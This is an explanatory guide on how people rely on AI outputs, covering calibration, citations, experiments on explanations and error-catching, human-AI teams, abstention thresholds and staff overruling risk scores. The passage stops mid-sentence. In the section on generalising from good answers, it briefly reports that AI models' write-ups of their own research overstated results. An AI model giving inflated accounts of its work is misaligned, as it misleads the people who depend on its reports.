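A model is well calibrated if it is right about 90 percent of the time when it states 90 percent confidence. Suppose a company checks 200 answers given with that confidence and finds that 150, or 75 percent, were correct. Its staff should then read "90 percent" as about 75 percent on this kind of question. Mayne and colleagues describe the calibration of language models as inconsistent, so the result may not hold for another task or another version of the model.

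A model that gives every answer 90 percent confidence, and is right 90 percent of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help staff choose which answers to check. As well as calibration, the company should test whether wrong answers tend to come with lower confidence than right ones.

People often judge an answer by how it is written rather than by a confidence score. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these judgements with the answers' accuracy and with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its standard explanations. The model's internal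 confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people did.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Changing the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, with phrases of doubt where it was low, improved people's judgements. The models in the study are now old, so the gap between people's confidence and the answers' accuracy may be different for newer ones. A deployer can still ask for short answers and base any expression of confidence on its own records of how often the model was right.

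### Citations

A citation lets a reader check whether a source supports a claim. It doesn't show that the model used the cited passage, or that the rest of the document is consistent with the claim. For example, a model might cite clause 14 of a contract, which allows the company to leave with 30 days' notice, when a schedule on page 52 imposes a fee for doing so.

To find out whether the model relied on the passage, the manager can change the notice period from 30 days to 90 in a copy of the contract. If the model did rely on it, the answer should change too. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that models sometimes ignore the material they receive and answer from what they learned in training. Some still classified a review as positive or negative after researchers had removed every word that expressed an opinion. If a model still reports a 30-day notice period after it has been removed from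 the contract, the model did not base its answer on the passage it cited.

Numbers need a different kind of citation because they may not appear in any document. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that reported that 31.3 percent of South African mobile users abandoned an online shop between the cart and the checkout. The calculation shows that 67.3 percent of visitors had put something in the cart and 36 percent had reached the checkout, so the 31.3 percent is a share of all visitors. Among people who had put something in the cart, about 47 percent gave up.

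Law and colleagues built a system that records each step of such a calculation and shows the steps when a reader points at the number. In two experiments with 90 people each, readers rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, with these citations than with no explanation. The participants rated the claims but did not use them to make decisions. The model still chooses which steps to attach to a claim, so a reader has to check that the steps match the claim.

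### From one good answer to the next

Suppose clause 14 does support the answer, and the manager then asks the model to calculate the cost of leaving. Language models' abilities are uneven, so the first correct answer is only weak evidence that the second will be correct, but people may read more into it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants learned whether someone had answered one question correctly, then judged whether that person would answer a different one correctly.

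The researchers could predict people's expectations of language models, but the models' successes did not always match those expectations. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because people who had seen its good answers trusted it with questions that it then got wrong.

A model's account of its own work can create the same false confidence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes an attempt to have two models invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, but the models' write-ups overstated the results. Deployers who ask a model for an analysis should therefore request the data, code and results, and check the main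 figures before reading the summary.

### Checking one answer from a document

The purchasing manager could check the answer about the contract with the following steps. The first three take a few minutes and may be enough when little depends on the answer.

1. Write down the exact claim and what the company will do if it is true, such as "We can leave on 30 days' notice without paying anything, so we will give notice on Monday."
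2. Open the cited page. Confirm that the passage exists, that it supports the whole claim, and that it comes from the current version of the contract.
3. Search the contract without the model for words such as "terminate", "fee" and "renewal", and read any amendments. Recalculate any figures from the original numbers.
4. Ask again in several new conversations without indicating the preferred answer. Include the reverse question: "Would we owe anything if we left early?" Contradictory answers are a reason to stop. Consistent ones are weak support, because a model can repeat the same mistake.
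5. Change the notice period in a copy of the contract, then delete the clause, and see whether the answer changes as it should.
6. If the answers conflict, or if a mistake would be expensive, have a lawyer read the contract before seeing the model's reasoning.

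## Whether explanations help people catch errors

Organisations often show staff an explanation with each output, hoping that they will notice when the output is wrong. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between set answers, with or without AI advice. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) People who got advice with explanations did better than people who worked unaided, by a standardised difference of 0.52. Most of that gain came from the advice, as people who also saw explanations did only 0.09 better than those who got advice alone. In the studies at low risk of bias, this difference was 0.05 and not statistically significant.

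A standardised difference is the gap between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary:

standardised difference = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

On a test with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a difference of 0.52 is about 5 points, 0.09 is about 1 point and 0.05 is half a point. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with advice and explanations outscores a randomly chosen unaided person about 64 percent of the time, but outscores one with advice alone only about 53 percent of the time. That last figure would be 50 percent if explanations made no difference.

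Haag rated the studies' risk of bias, considering factors such as how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they reported results selectively. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias and 0.11 in those that raised some concerns. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the overall gain from 0.09 to 0.07, which was no longer statistically significant. The kind of explanation made little difference. Feature attributions added 0.11, similar examples added 0.07 and counterfactuals subtracted 0.02, but chance could account for these differences.

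Most of these studies used post-hoc explanations, so they provide little evidence about interpretable models. Haag also measured only accuracy, not speed or what people learned for later cases. Explanations could still help a lot on a few tasks even if their average effect is close to zero.

### Agreeing more often without catching more errors

People can become more accurate without noticing any more of a system's mistakes. When there are only two possible answers,

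accuracy = (share of advice that is right × how often people follow it) + (share of advice that is wrong × how often people reject it)

If the system is usually right, people who simply agree with it more often will score higher.

This is roughly what happened in an experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people with some experience of used cars whether the asking prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable or too high. A language model had assessed each car from its photographs and specifications, and the researchers picked advertisements so that its advice was right 75 percent of the time. Half of the participants also saw a written explanation. They followed right advice more often, in 74.6 percent of cases compared with 69.9 percent. But they rejected wrong advice in 37.7 percent of cases, compared with 40.0 percent without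 explanations, a difference small enough to be chance. The formula then gives

without explanations: 0.75 × 69.9 + 0.25 × 40.0 ≈ 62.4 percent

with explanations: 0.75 × 74.6 + 0.25 × 37.7 ≈ 65.4 percent

Accuracy went up by 3 points although people caught no more errors. Someone who accepted all the advice without reading it would have scored 75 percent.

The researchers also showed some participants two extra verdicts, one based on the photographs alone and one on the specifications alone. These participants rejected 35.8 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 41.9 percent among those who saw only the overall verdict. The drop came from cars on which the two extra verdicts agreed, where the figures were 25.0 and 37.5 percent. Yet the researchers had arranged for the overall advice to be right equally often whether or not these verdicts agreed. Both came from the same model, so they could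 share mistakes. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict made no difference to what people did.

A study in which the advice is never wrong can't show whether explanations help people catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is an example. Its title is accurate, but the researchers used only cases where the AI was correct, so any increase in agreement with its advice counted as an improvement.

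### Combining people and AI

A deployer could also leave a decision entirely to the system or entirely to a person. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared these options with a combination of the two, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, by a standardised difference of 0.64, but worse, by 0.23, than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference to this, and neither did telling people how confident the AI was.

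Who was better at the task to begin with mattered much more. When people alone were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time on two tasks. People identified 81 percent of birds in photographs alone and 90 percent with the AI's help. When telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, they were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with help, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

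Berger, Burton and colleagues think these averages are too pessimistic (*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, 2025). They re-examined the 74 studies in the analysis and found that participants typically had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. Few experiments told participants the right answer after each case, which is called outcome feedback. Without it, participants can't learn that the AI tends to be wrong when it gives a certain kind of reason.

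When people had explanations but no feedback, they did worse with the AI than the better of the two, person or AI, did alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by an estimated 0.3, but the 95 percent interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative. Feedback made no detectable difference in experiments without explanations.

Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none tested its effect by giving it to some participants and not others. The studies with feedback may also have differed in other ways, such as easier tasks or clearer explanations. The idea is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that changes only the feedback.

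Even if feedback works, many workplaces would struggle to provide it. A factory can inspect a rejected part the same day, but Douglas County's risk score predicts outcomes two years ahead, and caseworkers may never hear what happened to a child whose report they screened out.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors might get more out of an explanation because they know a lot about the cases they judge. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised trial, published in 2023, with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0 percent of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points,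 or by 4.4 points when it came with an explanation based on the image.

In some cases, the researchers replaced the standard model's predictions with systematically biased ones, which lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of about 2 points could easily be chance, since the 95 percent interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial therefore does not rule out a modest benefit, but the explanations did not undo most of the damage. Jabbour says in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates about the model.

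A smaller experiment with ordinary advice had a similar result. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy alone and 87.7 percent with an AI's predictions. Adding a saliency map raised accuracy to 88.5 percent, but this further improvement was not significant.

Written reasoning from a language model looks more promising. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, while the others saw uncorrected advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Radiologists who read its step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little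 or no explanation. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

The figures for the wrong diagnoses give that conclusion little support. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning repeated its diagnosis 30.4 percent of the time. Those who saw little or no explanation did so 25.0 percent of the time when any explanation given was correct and 30.6 percent when it was not. Some of the overall gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 percent when it didn't. The reasoning still helped in an analysis that adjusted for whether the advice and explanation were correct, but it had no significant effect in the cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong.

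Another group of radiologists saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they adopted it in 63.3 to 80.0 percent of cases. The researchers suspect that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about what might be missing.

### Heat maps in a factory and a clinic

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from a Siemens electronics factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues had workers each inspect 200 product images for defects, such as missing or wrong components. Every worker saw a quality score from 0 to 100 and a reference picture of a faultless product. As in the X-ray studies, some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of where the defect might be.

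The heat map raised average accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent, counting good and defective products equally. Workers followed 98.6 percent of the AI's correct predictions, up from 93.5 percent, and overruled 96.9 percent of its wrong ones, up from 86.4 percent. They took about 5 seconds per image with or without the heat map. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heat maps did better than the AI alone, which had an accuracy of 95.6 percent.

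Senoner and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heat maps raised their accuracy too, from 79.1 to 83.8 percent. But here the gain came from following correct predictions more often, 82.1 percent of the time compared with 72.4 percent. Radiologists with heat maps overruled wrong predictions less often, 50.8 percent of the time compared with 57.7 percent without them. A hospital might still want the heat maps for the higher accuracy, but it could not count on them to help doctors catch the system's errors.

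### The cost of checking an answer

The heat map leaves less work for the factory workers in one experiment than for the radiologists in the other. A worker can compare the highlighted spot with the same spot on the reference picture and see that a component is missing. A radiologist also learns where to look, but still has to decide whether the shadow there is a lesion, which is the hard part of the task.

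This suggests that an explanation helps people catch errors when it makes the answer quicker to check. If one answer in ten is wrong and a check takes ten minutes, a person spends 100 minutes on checking for every error found. An explanation that cuts each check to one minute reduces that to ten minutes, which makes checking far more reasonable. An explanation that doesn't shorten the check adds reading, and people may take it as a reason to agree. Fok and Weld made the related argument in 2024 that people benefit from transparency when it lets them confirm or reject the answer, and Mishra and colleagues use this argument to interpret their own results. The explanations in the used-car experiment described how the model had reached its verdict but gave no new evidence about the car. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people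 defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations on two very different tasks. In one, people had to find the missing panel in an abstract visual pattern. They were no more accurate with a language model's explanations than with the AI's answer alone. In a separate experiment, 27 people saw the answer first and the explanation afterwards, and the explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

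The other task used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI's answers were right 60 percent of the time. People who saw a language model's explanations got 72.5 percent right, compared with 48.5 percent for people who saw only the answers. They also corrected 47.5 percent of the AI's wrong answers, against 27.5 percent in the other group. A reader can check a written argument about a written question line by line, but a verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to check.

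The effort of checking doesn't fully explain these results. Explanations written by human experts for the logic questions were much less useful, with 55.5 percent accuracy, although they were also in words. Each group had only 20 people. Cohen and colleagues also changed the model and the task together, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of checking effort. Checking effort still fits the evidence better than the idea that explanations help in general, but a deployer should treat it as a good guess until they have tested their own system.

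Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see how a model arrived at its prediction were sometimes less likely to notice its large errors. Mishra and colleagues, who summarise this result, attribute it to people concentrating on the model's reasoning instead of the case in front of them. An interpretable model may therefore not make its users more vigilant. For a doctor, reviewing the graphs of a pneumonia model at leisure, as in the asthma example, is a different task from deciding about one patient with the model's prediction on the screen.

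An explanation may also be wrong when the answer is right. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't be Fooled* with 160 online participants, who classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Each participant completed one round with one kind of help, then another without any.

| Help in the first round | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
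| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

People who read incorrect explanations overruled correct advice more often than the other groups with AI. They also seem to have learned less than people who read correct explanations, although the 9-point gap in the second round was no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. An organisation that uses explanations to train new staff has an additional reason to check that the explanations are true.

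### From online participants to trained staff

The people in the used-car experiment received £2.50 each for about 17 minutes' work. Online experiments like this one can show whether an explanation changes people's decisions, because researchers can randomly assign participants to versions that differ only in the explanation. But they can't show how often a caseworker or a radiologist would catch a mistake, because trained staff know the work, are accountable for the consequences, and often have information the system lacks.

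They may also read explanations more carefully, though there is reason to doubt this. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked online participants to predict which university students would drop out. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the opposite of the AI's suggestion, and 87 percent of the people who saw that explanation missed the instruction. In 44.8 percent of all cases, participants spent less than 5 seconds on the explanation.

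These people's quick decisions were at least as accurate as their slow ones, so their speed doesn't show that they were careless. Everyone who missed the instruction had already picked the answer that the AI then suggested, so they had little reason to read on. Participants took nearly twice as long when the AI disagreed with them. A busy nurse might sensibly spend less time on cases where the system agrees, but would then miss any error that both had made.

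Expertise only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The drop might differ in size in a clinic, because the researchers simulated the AI and made its first ten suggestions correct to win the radiologists' trust.

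Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant in how well people and AI performed together. Senoner and colleagues ran two experiments with professionals. Those shown heat maps caught more errors than those without them in one experiment, but fewer in the other. The ability to check an answer may therefore matter more than expertise. For example, the Allegheny County call screeners who resisted faulty risk scores had other information to check the scores against.

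A deployer can find out what explanations do for its own staff by giving them past cases with known outcomes, including some that the system got wrong. It should randomly choose who sees explanations and count separately how often each group follows right outputs and rejects wrong ones. This takes more wrong outputs than one might expect. Suppose ten people see explanations, ten don't, and each judges ten wrong outputs. If the first group rejects 50 out of 100 and the second 40, the difference is 10 points, but the 95 percent interval runs from about −4 to 24:

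10 ± 1.96 × √(50 × 50/100 + 40 × 60/100) ≈ 10 ± 14

The real uncertainty is larger, because ten decisions by the same person are not independent. A small trial can detect a large improvement like the one on the LSAT questions, but not a gain of 2 points. If explanations don't visibly change how many errors staff catch, the deployer can try telling staff directly where the system tends to err, and should not count the explanations as a safeguard when estimating how many mistakes human review will stop.

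## Teaching users when not to follow the system

A deployer can tell staff directly which cases a system handles badly, instead of hoping that they will work it out from explanations. Suppose a system checks insurance claims. Common claims make up 80 percent of the work, and the system is right about 95 percent of them, but it is right about only 60 percent of the rare ones. A claims officer is right about 80 percent of both. The system alone scores

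0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88 percent

If the officer accepts the system's answers on common claims and decides the rare ones unaided, the total is

0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92 percent

The extra 4 points come from the officer knowing where the system's error boundary is, since neither the officer nor the system has become any better at judging claims.

In practice, the officer will miss some rare claims and take over some common ones by mistake. Taking over a rare claim raises the chance of a right answer by 20 points, and taking over a common one lowers it by 15. If r is the share of rare claims that the officer takes over, and c is the share of common ones,

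accuracy = 88 + 4r − 12c

An officer who takes over half of the rare claims and a tenth of the common ones scores 88.8 percent, so most of the benefit is lost. A general warning to be sceptical could reduce accuracy. If it led the officer to decide 30 percent of claims unaided, regardless of type, accuracy would fall to 85.6 percent, lower than if the officer accepted every answer. Training therefore has to make people more selective, and a deployer has to check that they are better than the system at the cases they take over.

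### Boundaries that people can learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn an AI's error boundary from experience. Online workers played a game in which objects moved along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. The workers could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The researchers decided at random which kinds of object counted as defective, so workers could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

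In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and began to distrust Marvin on those, then lost more money on small blue ones. The worker made most of their mistakes in about the first 45 rounds, before working out that colour made no difference.

Workers did better when a simple rule described Marvin's errors. They earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also tended to fall as the number of visible features increased.

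How consistently Marvin failed also affected how well workers learned. When Marvin failed on 70 or 85 percent of one kind of object and never on anything else, workers still improved with practice, though the pattern was harder to learn. When Marvin also failed on 15 percent of all other objects, the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to half. A failure outside the pattern may lead people to abandon a rule that is mostly right.

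These results may overstate how well people learn. Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, but this may also have removed people who tried and could not find the pattern. Real systems also often have the harder kind of error boundary, where mistakes are more common in one group of cases but not limited to it. For example, the second version of Epic's sepsis model missed a larger share of cases among younger patients than among older ones, but it made mistakes in both groups.

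People who understand when a system fails can sometimes change the situation so that it works, instead of taking over. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers made AI players fail in particular situations. One AI failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. People who understood this could choose better moments to use the AI, and could also lure enemies out of that corner so that it would work.

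The paper suggests that a simpler and more consistent AI may make a better partner than a more capable one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues likewise argue in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss of accuracy. In the claims example, if the system's errors were spread evenly, so that it was correct on 88 percent of both common and rare claims, it would be as accurate as the original. But the officer would have no group of claims worth taking over, so the two together would score 88 percent instead of 92.

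### When a more accurate update makes results worse

Users build up their picture of what a system can do over many interactions, as *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) points out. An update can make that picture wrong overnight. Suppose the developer of the claims system releases a version that is right about 90 percent of both kinds of claim. Its overall accuracy rises from 88 to 90 percent. The officer, who doesn't know what has changed, goes on accepting its answers on common claims and deciding the rare ones:

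0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88 percent

The officer and the old version together scored 92 percent. Retraining the officer to accept every answer from the updated version would bring the score to only 90 percent. The update made the system better on rare claims, where the officer could already correct its errors, and worse on common ones, where the officer relied on it.

Bansal and colleagues report the same effect from a companion study: a more accurate update can reduce the accuracy of people and AI together if it brings new errors on cases that users have learned to trust. They measure how far an update avoids this by its backward compatibility:

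compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version got 880 of 1,000 claims right. The new one gets 900 right, but only 820 of those are among the original 880. Its compatibility is 820/880, or 93 percent, and it makes 60 new errors. Developers can penalise new errors during training. Buyers of the system usually can't, but they can run both versions on the same past cases and show staff the new errors before switching.

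### Reliability on similar cases

Staff may not need to memorise where a system is unreliable if the screen shows how reliable it is on each kind of case. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 American adults recruited online. Participants read facts about 40 people in California, such as their age, education and working hours, and judged whether each earned more than $80,000 a year. Four of the five groups had help from a model that was right 80 percent of the time. Everyone first practised on ten cases and learned after each one whether their answer was right.

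The researchers also trained a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. It was a decision tree, which sorts cases into groups using a series of questions. The best tree they could achieve was right only 66 percent of the time. The full tree had 517 nodes, too many to show people, so one group of participants saw only the first model's accuracy on similar people, next to its overall accuracy of 80 percent. Another group saw the first model's confidence in each prediction.

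| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction, and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |
| Prediction, and confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and the difference between those two could easily be due to chance. Accepting every prediction would have scored 80 percent, and people who knew the AI's overall accuracy still scored below that.

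The model was wrong about eight of the 40 people. The researchers chose the cases so that four of these errors came with low figures for confidence and for accuracy on similar cases, and four came with high ones. When the figure was low, the odds of following the wrong prediction were 39 percent lower for participants shown the model's confidence, and 45 percent lower for those shown its accuracy on similar cases, than for those who saw predictions alone. When the figure was high, the odds were 2.8 times as high with the confidence figure and 1.9 times as high with the accuracy figure.

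Across all eight errors, neither figure significantly changed how often people followed wrong predictions. People scored higher mainly because they followed correct predictions more often. Behzad and colleagues conclude that both figures helped people calibrate their trust. People did respond to the figures, but the reassuring ones offset much of the benefit of the warnings. An organisation could expect a better result from a system that is rarely overconfident than from one that makes its worst errors with high confidence.

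Participants also rated statements such as "I am confident that I know how the AI makes its suggestions", and their ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. People can apparently make better use of a system without feeling that they understand it better, so a deployer should not judge its staff training by asking trainees whether they understand the system.

Knowing an AI's weaknesses can also help when people have to act quickly. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, report better results in a task with constantly changing conditions after people learned about the AI's weaknesses. Operators in such a task have little time to study an explanation of each recommendation.

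### Lessons made from examples

Testing may reveal hundreds of errors, and someone has to turn them into a few rules that people can remember. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues automated this in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). They first recorded how people answered without AI, and when people with AI relied on it. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar cases in which people would do better by changing when they relied on the AI, for example by accepting its answers on images where they tended to ignore them.

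A language model then wrote a description of each group. The algorithm looked for a case outside the group that fitted the description well and one inside that fitted it badly, and the model used both to improve the description. One description was initially of a highway at night in various kinds of weather. After comparing this with a busy city street, the model added that the highway was clear and uncongested.

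Each group became a lesson. The trainee judged an example with the AI's answer on screen, then found out whether they and the AI were right. Next, they read the rule, saw how accurate people and the AI were on that kind of case, and browsed more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

The researchers tested this by asking participants whether blurred photographs of roads showed a traffic light. People were right 72 percent of the time on their own, and the AI was right 78 percent of the time. The lessons raised the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.2 percent compared with no lessons.

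In a second task, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model that was right 69 percent of the time. The researchers deliberately included subjects in which the model was much better or much worse than average, so there was a real difference to teach. The lessons had no effect, and showing people recommendations about when to use the AI, without lessons, made their results worse.

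In an earlier study, the same group asked people to write their own descriptions of where an AI failed. Only half of the descriptions were accurate, and the people who wrote the accurate ones did significantly better at the task. A trainer can ask for such a description to find out who has learned where the AI fails.

Letting people look for faults themselves can backfire. In a 2024 study with 234 participants, Gaole He and colleagues at Delft University of Technology had people debug an AI system, hoping that a critical look at its performance would help them rely on it more appropriately. Instead, people relied on the system less, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early on. In the claims example, an officer who reacted this way would take over more of the rare claims but also more of the common ones.

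### Letting the system hand over cases

Abstention means that a system passes a case to a person instead of answering when its confidence is below a threshold. Staff then don't have to recognise those cases themselves.

The right threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. Let p be the probability that an output is right, E the cost of a wrong decision, and R the cost of a review. If reviewers are always right, accepting an output costs (1 − p) × E on average, and reviewing it costs R. Accepting is cheaper when

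(1 − p) × E < R, or p > 1 − R/E

If an error costs £500 and a review costs £25, the system should hand over every case in which its confidence is below 95 percent. If an error costs £2,500, the threshold rises to 99 percent.

The payments in the game with Marvin worked the same way. Accepting a verdict that had probability p of being right earned 4p − 16(1 − p) cents on average. Pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting was better only if p was above 80 percent.

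Reviewers also make mistakes. If they are right with probability h, a review costs R + (1 − h) × E on average, and the threshold falls to h − R/E. With the first set of costs and reviewers who are right 80 percent of the time, the threshold would be 75 percent. Handing over a case at 78 percent confidence would cost £25 and gain only 2 points of accuracy, worth £10. A deployer should measure h on the cases the system actually hands over, because these may be harder for people too.

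All of this assumes that the system's confidence is well calibrated. Suppose it gives 1,000 outputs a confidence of 96 percent, and the threshold for accepting outputs without review is 95 percent. If the confidence is accurate, accepting them all leads to 40 errors, which cost £20,000, while reviewing them all would cost £25,000. If only 85 percent are right, there are 150 errors, which cost £75,000, three times the cost of reviewing them. If the system is underconfident, the deployer pays for reviews it doesn't need.

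To correct for this, the deployer can group past outputs by stated confidence, measure each group's accuracy, and set the threshold where measured accuracy reaches 95 percent. It should repeat this for different kinds of case, since outputs with the same confidence may be much less accurate for some of them, and again after any distribution shift. The system will still give some wrong outputs with high confidence, as it did by design for half of the wrong outputs in the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, and it will not abstain on these. Staff who assume the system refers every difficult case to them may check its remaining outputs less.

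The threshold also determines how many cases people have to review. If they get too many, they will hurry and make more mistakes. If they see only the hardest cases, they may lose practice with ordinary ones, the problem Bainbridge described in chemical plants.

### When staff use limits to dismiss a score

The child welfare teams in Douglas County had learned about some of the risk score's limits in training. Eiermann and colleagues found that the teams cited these limits to dispute scores they disagreed with, but never to question scores that supported their view. The teams argued that the tool gave too much weight to old records or to single factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked information about the family's circumstances.

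One team decided not to investigate a report that scored 19 out of 20, because the concerns on file were "from the past" and the agency had already looked into them. Another team, discussing suspected neglect, also thought a score of 19 was too high. A caseworker pointed out that the child had soap to wash with, even if only in small pieces, and had eventually got home from school.

Some of the teams' reasons were sound. For instance, the score could not reflect that a child now lived with a different adult. But a family's old records alone are no reason to think a score is too high, because the developers built the model from what later happened to children with similar records. The teams may still have been right not to investigate, since a high score does not show that a particular report is serious.

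In the two cases where a score changed the decision, it prompted the team to reconsider a concern. After seeing a score of 16, one team looked again at a child's cuts, which might have been scratches, though nobody could rule out abuse. After seeing a score of 20, another team told colleagues already handling an open report on the child about a new allegation of sexual abuse.

Underreliance like this resembles algorithm aversion, a term that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced in 2015. They found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often avoided it, even if they had also seen it do better than a person. But the Douglas County teams had little chance to see their tool fail, because the recordings began soon after it arrived and it predicts outcomes up to two years ahead. Eiermann and colleagues also found no principled resistance to the tool. The teams seem to have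 trusted their own judgement and used the tool's limits to defend that judgement.

That judgement can miss a lot. *Better Together* calculates that most children first confirmed as victims of maltreatment in California between 2014 and 2019 had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. However, the Northampton County trial by Baron and colleagues showed that child welfare staff do not always disregard scores.

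The problem also occurs in baggage screening, not just child welfare. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that both novice and expert screeners are often less accurate with an AI's help than the AI is alone. Screeners who accepted all the AI's answers would match its accuracy, so those who do worse must be overruling more right answers than wrong ones.

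People may be more willing to use a system if they have some control over its output. *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* reports three experiments in which users who could adjust a system's recommendations trusted it more and followed it more. That helps if people rely on the system too little, but those who follow it more may also follow more of its mistakes. A supervisor could instead ask anyone who overrules a score to write down which relevant fact the system lacked, and later compare those reasons with what happened.

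### What documentation and training should contain

Mozannar and colleagues gave trainees a one-page human-AI card before the lessons. It was based on the model card, a standard summary that developers publish with a model. The card listed the AI's inputs and outputs, the source of its training data, what it was trained to do, the average accuracy of the AI and of people, and the AI's accuracy on different kinds of case. The researchers regard this as the minimum that people should know before they use the AI. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls details of an AI's accuracy on particular kinds of case "behaviour descriptions", and proposes that developers write them from what they learn in testing.

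Documentation should group cases by something users can see before they know the answer, such as the weather or the time of day. The card for the road photographs instead gave the AI's accuracy as 62 percent for images with one to four traffic lights and 86 percent for images with none. A user trying to find out whether there is a traffic light can't tell which figure applies.

Documentation should also say in which direction each limit is likely to push the output, and what staff should do about it. Otherwise they can cite any limit against any output they dislike. For the Douglas County tool, part of the card might look like this:

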